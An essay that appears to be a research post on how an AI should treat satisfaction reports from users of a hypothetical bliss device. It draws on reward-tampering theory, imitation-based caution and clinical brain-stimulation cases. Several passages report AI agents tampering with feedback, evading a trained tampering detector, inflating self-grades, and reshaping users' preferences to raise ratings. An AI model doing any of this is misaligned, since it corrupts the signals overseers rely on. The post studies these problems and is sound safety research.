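An AI that maximises expected value has a reason to want volunteers. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) cites I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that evidence gathered without any loss can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. With the figures above, an AI with no evidence leaves people alone, because the device's average value is −4. If it can hear from one volunteer first, it will promote the device if she says she is satisfied and otherwise do nothing. There is a 28.5% chance that the device is good and she says she is satisfied, and a 7% chance that it is bad and she says the same. The trial is therefore worth 2.85 − 0.70 = 2.15 for each person who might later use the device. Knowing the truth would be worth 3.

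The volunteer in this trial bears the risk. If the state is permanent, she loses 4 on average. But two future users would together gain 4.3, and with a billion future users her loss would hardly affect the calculation. An AI that reasoned like this would have good reason to recruit volunteers, and might not wait for curious people to come forward.

London and Mohseni note that Good's theorem can also fail when an agent's actions change the probabilities of the facts it is trying to learn, or when other people react to the information. For example, a well-publicised trial might change what people want from the device, which is what the AI was trying to find out.

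A worst-case agent may see no point in the trial. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) analyses an agent that has a range of probabilities instead of a single one and judges each plan by its lowest average payoff over that range. If the agent's probability that the device is good ranges from 20% to 40%, perfect information is worth 2 to it by Iskandar's definition. If the range is 0% to 100%, perfect information is worth nothing, because in the worst case the device is certainly bad and the agent was going to avoid it anyway.

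One volunteer's report could even harm this second agent. If the agent had to promote the device whenever the volunteer was satisfied, its worst-case value would be −1, since one in ten volunteers would report satisfaction with a bad device. If it could ignore her report, it would, and the trial would make no difference.

However, pessimists don't always undervalue information. Iskandar gives an example with two possible states and two options, where one option is worth +1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the other option is the reverse. Perfect information is worth 2 to a worst-case agent that knows nothing about which state is real, but no more than 1 to any agent with a single set of probabilities. The worst-case agent values the information so highly because neither option is safe. With the bliss device, leaving people as they are is a safe option. But a worst-case AI that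 thought ordinary life might also be terrible could be at least as eager for volunteers as an averaging one.

Another kind of worst-case agent would give something up to stay ignorant. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) discusses an agent that reapplies its worst-case rule after each observation to whatever remains possible. The agent can foresee that observing will lead it to choose badly by its present standards, so it would rather not look. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld took this as evidence that the rule is flawed. An AI of this design might try to prevent a harmless trial of the bliss device.

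### What a person might never do

An AI can also be cautious by staying close to what a trusted person would do. Chatbot developers already do something like this when they train a model to earn high rewards but penalise it for departing too far from a base model trained to imitate human text. Cohen and colleagues argue that this restraint is weakest in new situations. The imitator has no record of what people do there, so it must give some probability to actions that people would never take, and a reward-seeking AI can exploit those actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that once a simple unprecedented event has occurred, some plan earns nearly the highest possible reward while departing from the imitator only by a limited amount. For a given event, that limit doesn't depend on how much human behaviour the imitator has learned from.

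One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The AI played a teacher, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. When it was allowed to depart only slightly from the base model, it learned to say nothing for most of the conversation. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Hardly any real teacher would behave like this, but the base model gave silence some probability, and once the silence had begun, continuing it barely increased the departure from the base model.

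The first successful trial of the bliss device would be a new event of this kind. No one has had to decide what to do about a contented user of the device, so an imitator's predictions of what people would do next would be very uncertain. An AI that wanted to promote the device would therefore have the most freedom to do so just after the trial, when the result had given it a reason to promote it.

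The usual method tells the AI to avoid what it knows the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues prefer the rule "Don't do anything I might never do", which also excludes actions the AI isn't sure the person would ever take. To follow it, they use the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator considers its most probable models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

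Suppose the person is a health official, and the AI has three models of what she would do after one good trial. The first gives a 40% chance that she would offer the device to the public, the second 10% and the third zero. If the AI assigns these models probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, an ordinary imitator would offer the device 23% of the time. The pessimistic imitator would never offer it on its own initiative.

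An AI that learns by imitating a person doesn't have to ask for help forever. In a toy simulation by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, an AI imitated a travel agent by choosing restaurants for fussy clients, who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. It asked the human agent for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. They also prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge, it stays unlikely when the imitator takes over. The proof assumes that one of the imitator's models describes the person exactly, which they admit is often unrealistic.

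For this imitator, a volunteer's satisfaction is evidence about the device but not about the official, so it can't end the AI's caution by itself. The official's decisions can end it. If three good reports convince her to start offering the device to the public, the imitator will learn to do the same.

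## What can reports from inside an altered state prove?

The reports that might persuade a health official to offer the bliss device would all come from its users. These are inside reports, which are judgements of a state by someone who is in it or has been changed by it. The device acts on the brain, which people use both to enjoy their lives and to judge them. A user's satisfaction might therefore mean that her life has improved, or only that the device has changed how she judges it. The calculations so far have mostly treated reports as honest and independent, but users whose judgement has changed could all sincerely agree and still be wrong.

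### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this problem a mathematical form. An ordinary decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each state. In a corrupt reward decision process, each state has two rewards. The designers care about the true reward, but the AI sees only the observed reward. A corruption function connects the two, and it can differ from state to state:

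$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

Here $\dot R(s)$ is the true reward of state *s*, $\hat R(s)$ is the observed reward, and $C_s$ is the corruption function for that state. In most states $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot's reward sensor shorts out under the shower and shows the highest possible reading, so $C_s$ turns every true reward there into 1.

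With the bliss device, the user takes the place of the sensor. Her report is the observed reward, the device's real value to her is the true reward, and $C_s$ describes what the device does to her judgement. If the device alters that judgement, her reports are a tampered channel, meaning that the state she is judging has altered her feedback about it. Adding volunteers would average out ordinary noise in the reports but wouldn't correct an error that the device produces in everyone.

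### Two worlds with the same reports

Everitt and colleagues measure an AI's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knew the truth from the start. In their No Free Lunch theorem, they prove that if the AI can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function, the worst-case regret of any strategy is at least half that of the worst strategy.

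The proof pairs every possible world with another in which the true rewards are reversed. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so a state with true reward *r* in one world has 1 − *r* in the other. The corruption function also differs, so that the AI observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. The more true reward it earns in one world, the less it earns in the other, so no strategy can do well in both.

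Suppose people rate ordinary life at 0.5 and the device at 1. In the honest world, both ratings are accurate. In the mirror world, ordinary life is still worth 0.5, but the device is worth 0 and makes its users report 1. Over 100 days, an AI that keeps people on the device has a regret of 0 in the honest world and 50 in the mirror world; for an AI that keeps them off it, these figures are reversed. An AI that decides by coin toss each morning has an expected regret of 25 in either world, and no strategy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

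Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, models the argument as a game in which one of two buttons earns a point each round and a scorekeeper reports the results. If the reports reverse, either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started reporting the opposite of the truth, and further play can't show which. Independently checking the true result of a single round would settle it. Nobody has such a check for the bliss device, because no instrument measures how good a life is.

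The theorem is strong partly because it allows for any kind of corruption, however far-fetched. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an AI that knows that only a few states are corrupt, can move freely between states, and operates in a world where high rewards are common. They show that it can still do almost as badly as possible, even if it treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones. Once it has seen every state, it settles in the one that looks best, which may be corrupt. With ten risky states, it could lose 90% of the reward it might have had.

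### Judging a state from outside it

In the standard set-up, an AI learns the reward of a state only by being in that state, so nothing contradicts a corrupt state's high reading. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the AI learn about one state while it is in another. For example, a robot that gets a falsely high reward reading in the shower could leave and ask someone in the kitchen how valuable showering is.

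Suppose there are two states, A and B, each worth either 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the AI's readings. If the AI reads A as 0 and B as 1 both when it is in A and when it is in B, the readings must be right, because any other answer would mean that both states corrupt its readings. If it could read each state only while in that state, the same two readings would rule out only one of the four possible answers, that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.

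More generally, suppose at most *q* states are corrupt. The AI can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case it takes a majority vote. If two states might be corrupt, that vote requires observations from five different states. A million people on the bliss device would count as only one of these, since they would all be judging the device from the same state.

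Everitt and colleagues compare several sources of feedback by this standard:

| Source of feedback | Can it overcome corruption? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | Only if no state is corrupt, because each state is judged from inside |
| Watching a person act | Often not, because her actions mainly concern states within easy reach |
| Stories about what people value | Yes, if the AI can hear about each state in enough different places |
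| Careful evaluations by a supervisor | Yes, if the AI can receive them somewhere safe, such as the lab |

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI and a person work together, but only the person knows the goal, so the AI infers it by watching her act. Some researchers thought this would protect the AI from corruption, since it treats what it observes only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample with two states. In one state, the AI always sees the person make the move that favours staying. She may want to stay, or she may be trying to leave while the state makes the AI misread her. The example is set up so that the pair would leave half the time in either case, so the AI can't tell from the outcomes which is true. If the AI assigns corruption a low probability, it concludes that she wants to stay and keeps her there permanently. An AI could make the same mistake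 with a bliss user who keeps switching her device back on.

The positive results assume that corruption depends on where the AI is, not on what it is judging. This is plausible for a faulty sensor, but less so for stories that share a prejudice or a supervisor who makes the same mistake everywhere. Even a supervisor whom the device has never affected may be a poor standard. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between pieces of text, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

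Decoupled feedback has a more basic limit for the bliss device, because the theorem requires that somebody outside a state can observe its value. Doctors and friends can see whether the device ruins a user's health, work or relationships, but they can't observe what the bliss is like. If that experience is most of what makes the device good or bad, they can say little about its value. Former users may remember the bliss, but they count as outsiders only if the device's effect on their judgement has worn off.

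Everitt and colleagues also suggest a partial defence that needs no extra feedback, in which the AI picks at random from all the states with high observed rewards instead of choosing the highest. If high rewards are common and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret is no more than about 0.06. An AI with a thousand well-rated ways to improve people's lives would then probably not pick the bliss device. But this only makes the mistake less likely, and the AI still wouldn't know whether the device was good.

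### Three explanations for a satisfied volunteer

An AI that allows for tampering needs at least three hypotheses about the device: it is good, it is bad and users would say so, or it is bad but users would report satisfaction anyway. For simplicity, we can assume that everyone on a good device reports satisfaction, and that nobody on a bad device does if users can say it is bad.

| Hypothesis | Before the trial | After any number of satisfied reports |
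|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Bad, and users would say so | 0.60 | 0 |
| Bad, but users would report satisfaction anyway | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The first satisfied volunteer rules out a bad device that users would complain about. Her report doesn't help the AI decide between a good device and a bad one that makes people praise it, because she would report satisfaction with either. The odds stay at 3 to 1 in favor of the good device. The AI's probability that the device is good therefore rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, leaving a residual doubt of 0.25. More satisfied volunteers wouldn't change these probabilities.

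An AI that maximises expected value may go ahead despite residual doubt. Suppose it sees a 25% chance that a device is bad, and a good device is worth +10. If a bad one is worth −10, the expected value is 7.5 − 2.5 = +5, so the AI goes ahead. If a bad one is worth −100, the expected value is 7.5 − 25 = −17.5, so the AI holds back permanently. The expected value is zero when a bad device is worth −30.

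If the AI penalizes uncertainty, the doubt affects its decision at lower stakes. When the AI had only two hypotheses, subtracting 0.1 times the variance delayed its approval until the second volunteer. With three hypotheses and a harm of 10, the same penalty lowers the average from +5 to −2.5, so the AI never approves the device on these reports alone.

Some people would probably dislike even a good device, so a long run of unanimous praise would count against it, as it did with the leading questionnaire. If 5% of users would dislike a good device but none would dislike one that alters judgement, the AI's probability that the device is good falls below 2% after 100 reports, all of them satisfied. Gunn and colleagues point out a similar suspicion of unanimity in ancient Jewish law, under which the court acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty of a capital crime.

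### How much suspicion is reasonable?

The result depends heavily on the 10% that the AI gave to tampering. If we keep the probability of a good device at 0.30 and change only how the rest is divided between the two kinds of bad device, we get:

| Initial probability that the device is bad but praised | Highest belief that it is good | Harm above which an expected-value AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
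| 0 | 1.00 | None |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 300 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 4.3 |

An AI that gives tampering no weight loses its caution after the first satisfied volunteer. Under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. At the other extreme, if an AI is sure that users would praise any bad device, its belief stays at 0.30 however many users are satisfied.

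Too much suspicion would also prevent an AI from recognising real improvements. Learning to read changes how people judge the value of reading, and most people who can read are glad they can. An AI that dismissed every judgement from people changed by an experience would have to ignore these readers.

The AI can't learn from the reports which row of the table to use. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) explain in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an AI that treats feedback as evidence needs to know how likely each kind of feedback would be under each possible reward function. The AI never observes the true reward, so it can't learn these likelihoods from its data, and its designers have to specify them. Designers often assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they want. This assumption leaves out feedback that the AI has tampered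 with, so using it for the bliss device amounts to choosing the top row.

They also describe an AI that avoids the problem by predicting what feedback people would have given if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Such an AI could predict what people would want if it had never offered them the device. Satisfied users wouldn't mislead it, but it also couldn't learn much from them if they were right.

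Language models may not weigh this kind of evidence evenly. Nik Khah gave several open models the button game and an independent check that settled whether the scorekeeper was honest. A model with 72 billion parameters caught every lying scorekeeper, but it also called an honest one a liar 38% of the time when nothing in the game had changed. It made no mistakes in that situation when the prompt stated the answer. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing, and newer models might do better.

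Even when the two Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, they usually still believed its reports about a new pair of buttons. An AI might likewise recognise that the device distorts its users' judgement and promote it anyway because they recommend it.

### When the AI influences its evaluators

The device alters people's judgement, and an AI that learns from their ratings may also have an incentive to alter it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but once he has changed, he rates each further step at +100. An AI that maximises the total of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if there are more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement have roughly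 this objective. An AI scored on the current satisfaction of bliss users would have a similar incentive to enrol people who objected.

Feedback can also mislead an AI when nobody's judgement has changed. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a language model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it usually ranked the one without the word higher. But a reward model trained on these rankings scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of new pairs. Further training raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%.

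This happened because a ranking shows which answer is better but not why. Satisfaction with the bliss device is similarly ambiguous, since it could come from a better life or from lower standards. Developers might also miss the error. In Wu's experiments, corrupting between a sixth and a third of the preference labels halved the strength of the reward signal but barely changed the usual measure of accuracy.

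Removing the incentive to give a high rating helps, but may not be enough. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had small models grade their own work. When the grade was also the reward, one model gave its summaries nearly full marks while their measured quality stayed at about 0.05 out of 1. The models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward. They overrated their arithmetic, where the right answer is clear, little or not at all. The value of permanent bliss is at least as open to interpretation as the quality of a summary, so volunteers with nothing to gain could still overrate it.

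### Evidence that could separate the hypotheses

Doubt remains only while the AI keeps collecting the same kind of evidence. It could learn more by asking users to rate other things too. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a related method, in which the agent takes one action and receives feedback on another, independently chosen action. If tampering raises every rating by the same amount, it doesn't change how actions compare, so the agent has no reason to tamper.

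They tested this in a simulated world where an agent collected apples and could corrupt its feedback by moving some blocks. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes. The best decoupled agent did so in 6%, the same rate as an agent whose feedback could not be corrupted. Penalising tampering worked badly. They trained a detector that caught all tampering in a test on a separate agent, but an agent trained against the detector learned to evade it and tampered in 84% of episodes.

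Suppose an unaltered judge would give the device 6 out of 10 and ordinary life 4. If the device adds 3 points to everything its users rate, they give the device 9 and ordinary life 7, and the comparison is still correct. If it adds 3 points only to their rating of the device, they give the device 9 and ordinary life 4, and the comparison exaggerates the device's value. Uesato and colleagues call an action that raises its own rating "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that such actions break the assumption behind their proof.

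The AI could test users' judgement by asking about faults it already knows of, such as a badly cooked meal or an error in their pay. If they approve of everything, their satisfaction with the device is weak evidence. If they complain about the meal, their judgement is at least partly intact, though the device might still have changed their opinion of it.

Before anyone volunteers, the AI could also check whether the reports would be a fair test. Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that forecasts the reward it will observe after an action in two ways, first from its model of the world, including its own sensors, and then from its beliefs about what is valuable. It takes only actions for which the two forecasts agree. Suppose an AI gives the device a 30% chance of being good and plans to take reports at face value. Its beliefs about value then imply a 30% chance that a volunteer will report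 satisfaction. If its knowledge of the brain implies that every volunteer will report satisfaction, the mismatch is a warning that the reports are not a fair test.

This rule would prevent the AI from starting the trial itself, but it wouldn't stop people from volunteering. It also requires the two forecasts to agree whenever the sensors are working, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure this. For the bliss device, the forecast would have to draw on what is already known about induced pleasure, including whether people who praised it also chose to keep it, and what they gave up to do so.

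## What have people in induced pleasure said and done?

Nobody has lived in permanent bliss, so an AI forecasting what users of the bliss device would report has to work from the nearest cases, which are a few patients with electrodes in their brains and the volunteers in trials of mind-altering drugs. This evidence is poor because nearly all of these people were ill, each electrode case describes a single patient, and for some of those patients only the doctors' account of their feelings survives. But it bears on two questions whose answers were assumed in the calculations: whether people who can't get enough of a state enjoy it, and whether they still want it once they are out of it.

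### Two patients who kept pressing

The psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950 and did much of this work at Tulane University in New Orleans. His best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and suicidal depression who was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. The experiment is notorious because Heath was trying to make him heterosexual. Heath also gave B-19 a button to stimulate his own brain.

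B-19 soon concentrated on the septal region, a deep brain area that researchers had linked to pleasure. He pressed the button 1,200 times in one three-hour session, or about once every nine seconds, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, which takes the figures from a 1972 paper by Heath. He protested each time the staff took the button away. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) list pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and confidence among the states that he reported and they observed.

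The second patient was a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus to relieve chronic pain. Portenoy and colleagues described her in the journal *Pain* in 1986, and Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reprints part of their account. She found that the current also produced erotic sensations, most strongly when she ran it continuously at 75% of the maximum and added short bursts at full power. At her worst she did this all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She kept using the device despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. She also developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current.

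An AI that infers what people want from their choices would conclude that both patients valued the stimulation very highly. The woman gave up her health and her family life for it, and what people give up for something is usually good evidence of how much they value it. But at times she also begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, and each time she demanded it back after a short break. In the last two years that the case report covers, her compulsive use came with anxiety attacks, a feeling of detachment from herself, bouts of heavy drinking and almost complete inactivity.

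### Wanting without liking

Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure*, offer an explanation for this kind of behaviour. They distinguish liking, which is the pleasure itself, from wanting, which is the pull that something exerts on a person's attention and actions. The two normally occur together, but wanting can occur without liking, and a person may then pursue something she neither likes nor expects to like. Berridge and Kringelbach think this happens in some drug addictions.

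Electrodes in certain parts of a rat's brain make it eat much more voraciously without showing any more signs of enjoying the food. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes similar results in humans. When ordinary people took L-DOPA, a medicine that causes surges of dopamine in the brain, their ratings of pleasure did not rise. When amphetamine or L-DOPA released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, the size of the surge poorly predicted how much people liked the drug, but it was much better at predicting how much more of it they wanted. A literal version of Marcus's dopamine drip might therefore leave people craving the drip without enjoying it.

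Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that either of the two patients' electrodes caused much real pleasure. They note that Heath never quoted B-19 as saying that the stimulation felt nice. It aroused him but didn't bring him to orgasm or take the place of sex. Instead, it made him want more sex and want to press the button again. When doctors stimulated the woman's electrode in the clinic, she described erotic sensations mixed with anxiety, and she was extremely thirsty.

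That seems a little too strong. Moan and Heath state that B-19 reported pleasure, though they don't quote him, and Portenoy and colleagues call the woman's response "pleasurable". The lack of a direct quotation is weak evidence that a patient felt nothing good. But Heath hoped to find pleasure, and the neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein later accused him of working without controls and reading what he wanted into his data. So the current may have distorted what B-19 reported, and Heath may have distorted it further when he wrote it down. Berridge and Kringelbach also accept that other electrodes may have caused real pleasure, and that future ones might.

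It is safer to conclude only that heavy use of brain stimulation is poor evidence of enjoyment. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (Heath, 1963) reported on two patients and concluded that people will stimulate some regions of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

Suppose an AI initially thinks a user is equally likely to like the state or only to want it. Suppose also that she would press the button constantly with probability 0.9 if she liked the state and 0.8 if she only wanted it. Seeing her press it constantly then raises the AI's belief that she likes it from 50% to about 53%. A thousand more presses would add almost nothing, because they have the same cause as the earlier ones. An AI that didn't distinguish wanting from liking would go much further wrong, because it would treat every press as a choice in favour of the state and become almost certain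 that she was enjoying it.

Wanting can also look unlike craving. In a small study of depression, doctors put electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, and the patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. One patient noticed no change when the current started but remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen the cathedral and meant to visit it. He went the day after his operation.

### The patient who asked to be a little happier

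A third case is harder to explain as craving alone, because the patient rated his feelings at each level of stimulation. He was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and his electrodes were also in the nucleus accumbens. They had already helped with his symptoms when he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him each time to score his well-being and his anxiety out of 10. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, gives the results:

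| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | near normal | near normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he broke into a huge smile and compared the feeling to being high on drugs, which is much better evidence of pleasure than a count of button presses. His answer at 5 volts may be even more informative, because he complained about the state even though it was close to ecstasy. Like a bliss user who can still complain about a badly cooked meal, he had evidently kept some of his judgement, so his rating of 10 at 4 volts deserves some weight.

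He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, he said that he felt fine but asked whether he could have a higher setting, because he needed to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. He made this request in a roughly normal mood, with a clear memory of what 4 volts was like. He was observing one state from another, as Everitt and colleagues recommend. The case is imperfect because the current was still on at 3 volts, and experiencing 4 volts might have left him wanting more whether or not it was good for him.

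Synofzik refused and told the patient that people should leave room for their moods to go up and down naturally. He and two colleagues later wrote in a paper that raising someone's happiness this way was not necessarily unethical. They objected because nobody had shown it to be beneficial, and the costs and risks were considerable. The patient gave in, went home at 3 volts, and after a while stopped coming to his check-ups. Nobody knows whether he found a doctor who would raise the voltage, or whether he would have been glad of the increase.

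Specialists disagree about what would happen to people like him. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, told Frank that stimulating the reward system produces patients who keep demanding more current. Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist who stimulates that system, answered that he had never seen even mild mania in patients with electrodes in one of its main pathways. In his experience, the worst effect of too much current was a tingling like the feeling of having drunk too much coffee.

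### Choosing the state from outside it

The clearest case of someone choosing an altered state while out of it is that of a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) reports that three years after surgeons placed electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a region involved in movement, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and his doctors judged him incapable of making his own decisions. When they adjusted the current, his insight came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed. No setting controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) recall that the margin between too little stimulation and too much had shrunk as the disease advanced.

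The patient could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off, lucid but bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move and look after himself. His doctors asked him with the stimulation off, when they considered him competent, and he chose the psychiatric ward. They had him legally committed, as he wished.

This is good evidence that a sane person can choose a state that will cloud his judgement, and an AI that dismissed every such choice would have kept him in bed. It is weak evidence that he liked being manic, because the stimulation that made him manic also let him walk. An AI that recorded only that he had chosen stimulation might credit the mania with the value of being able to walk. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On Off Discrepancies in medical decision making*, suggest asking patients about their treatment once with the device on and once with it off, to see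 whether their answers differ.

Mayberg's first patient was a former nurse with severe depression, whose doctors had told her to expect nothing in particular. During the operation, they tried the lowest contact on the electrode at 9 volts, and nothing happened. When they moved to the next contact and reached 6 volts, she asked whether they were doing something to her, because she had felt a sudden great calm. She compared it to finding the first shoots of spring after a long winter. When they turned the current off, the feeling went, but she could still say that she had lost something. Expectation is an unlikely explanation, because she noticed the change without being told when it would come. In Mayberg's patients the lasting improvement came on slowly, over months, and had nothing to do with euphoria.

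Patients can also be satisfied with a treatment that has not brought its intended benefit. One woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder was really happy with her brain stimulation although it had not reduced her symptoms. Her doctors could distinguish her satisfaction from the treatment's success because they measured success separately.

### How a regulator treated euphoria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already had to judge favourable results from MDMA, a drug that often causes euphoria and is sold illegally as ecstasy. Lykos Therapeutics applied to market it, together with psychotherapy, as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. In June 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 that the treatment had not been shown to work and 10 to 1 that its benefits had not been shown to outweigh its risks, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA PTSD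 drug* (2024). In August the FDA rejected the application and asked for another large trial.

One concern was that most participants had correctly guessed whether they had received MDMA or a placebo, as Scientific American's *FDA’s Rejection of MDMA Psychotherapy for Trauma Draws Criticism from Psychedelic Experts* reports. People who know they received MDMA may expect to improve and rate themselves as better for that reason. In its rejection letter, which became public in September 2025, the FDA (2025) advised the company to measure participants' expectations at the start, check at the end who had guessed their treatment, and consider giving one group a low dose of MDMA for comparison. Trials of the bliss device would have an extreme version of this problem, since nobody could mistake a placebo for bliss. A weak setting might serve as a comparison, but users would probably recognize that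 too.

The agency also wanted few or no participants who had taken MDMA or other psychedelics before, because people who already think well of a drug may bias the results. Lykos replied that about 30% of the participants in its earlier, mid-stage trials had used MDMA, and that the FDA had known this before the final trials began. The company also said, according to Reason's *Advocates of MDMA-Assisted Psychotherapy Complain That the FDA Moved the Goalposts* (2025), that previous users and other participants had much the same results in the final trials. If so, prior use probably didn't produce the benefit, though the similar results don't show what either group had expected.

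The dispute over euphoria is the most relevant to an AI. The trial manual defined an adverse event as something undesirable and excluded positive effects. The FDA wanted staff to record euphoria and mood changes even when participants welcomed them, because such effects are signs that people may abuse a drug. Its guidance had listed euphoria as a key observation since 2017. Psychedelic Alpha notes that Lykos acknowledged not directly assessing such effects in its final trials. Reason found the objection "a bit puzzling", since neither the participants nor the researchers had thought the effects unwelcome.

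The FDA's position makes sense once wanting is distinguished from liking. People may keep taking a drug that feels wonderful after it has stopped doing them any good, so a report of euphoria is a reason to look more closely at what they do later. The agency treated pleasure as a warning, whereas a satisfaction-seeking AI would count it in the drug's favour. The agency could do this because it had a separate measure of benefit, the symptoms of post-traumatic stress. For the bliss device, pleasure is the main benefit, so a regulator would have to count it as both a benefit and a warning. Otherwise it would either reject even a device worth +10 or overlook the risk that people would keep using a device that no longer did them any good.

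*Q3 2026 Recap* (Derman, 2026) reports that Lykos, now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals, resubmitted its application between July and September 2026. The FDA may also be changing its approach. In September, four FDA staff members described a new framework for making psychedelic therapies available more quickly, according to *FDA Officials Lay Out Plan To Make Psychedelic Therapies Available To Patients* (Angell, 2026). But no psychedelic had been approved by late November, when *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?* (Parrish, 2026) described the companies Compass and Usona as competing to be first.

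### After the drug has worn off

Compass's drug is a form of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, and it provides some of the better evidence that an altered state can do people lasting good. The altered state ends within a day. In a trial on depression that had resisted other treatments, 39% of the patients who took two full doses had improved by at least a quarter on a standard scale by the sixth week. *New 6-Month Data From Second Phase 3 Trial Confirms Rapid Effect* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the response lasted through week 26. Clinicians scored symptoms from interviews held months after the drug had left the patients' bodies, so the scores are not straightforward reports from inside the altered state, although a drug that permanently changed someone's outlook could still affect their answers.

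The result would rightly make an AI less suspicious of altered states in general. It has limited relevance to permanent bliss, because the scale measures patients' symptoms of depression, not what they thought of the experience. A patient can be glad that an afternoon in an altered state helped her depression without wanting to spend her life in that state.

### What the record implies for permanent bliss

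An AI could reasonably guess from these cases that many of the first volunteers would probably praise the bliss device, some would ask for a higher setting, and a few might find it too much. That supports the trial loop's premise that volunteers will report satisfaction. The cases are much weaker evidence about whether those reports would be right, because the most useful evidence came from turning something off or down. The Tübingen patient could compare five settings, the man with Parkinson's could decide with the current off, and the psilocybin patients went back to ordinary life. Users of a permanent device could not make such comparisons.

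Of the cases here, the woman with the thalamic electrode comes closest to a bad state that people cling to, but she complained about it and at times begged to be rid of the stimulator. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people can still object to a compulsive state while they are in it. But if Berridge and Kringelbach are right, she could complain because the current produced strong wanting and little liking, so she still noticed her distress. A device that also produced liking might remove the distress and the complaints while doing the same damage to her health and family life.

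## Should the verdict come from before, during or after the state?

Suppose the bliss device passes every check so far. A volunteer enjoys it, she still complains when a meal is bad, and she gives the same answers every month. But the device has changed what she cares about most, from her pupils and friends to the bliss. Before the trial she would have rated a life on the device at −10. She now rates it at +10, and she is sincere both times.

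In Everitt and colleagues' problem, a corrupted sensor hid a true reward that the AI was trying to find. Here there may be no hidden reward. The AI knows how the state feels and how people judge it, but people apply different standards to the same life before and after entering the state. A thousand more volunteers might confirm that people object before they enter and approve afterwards, but the AI still wouldn't know which judgement to learn from.

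### A recommendation from vampires

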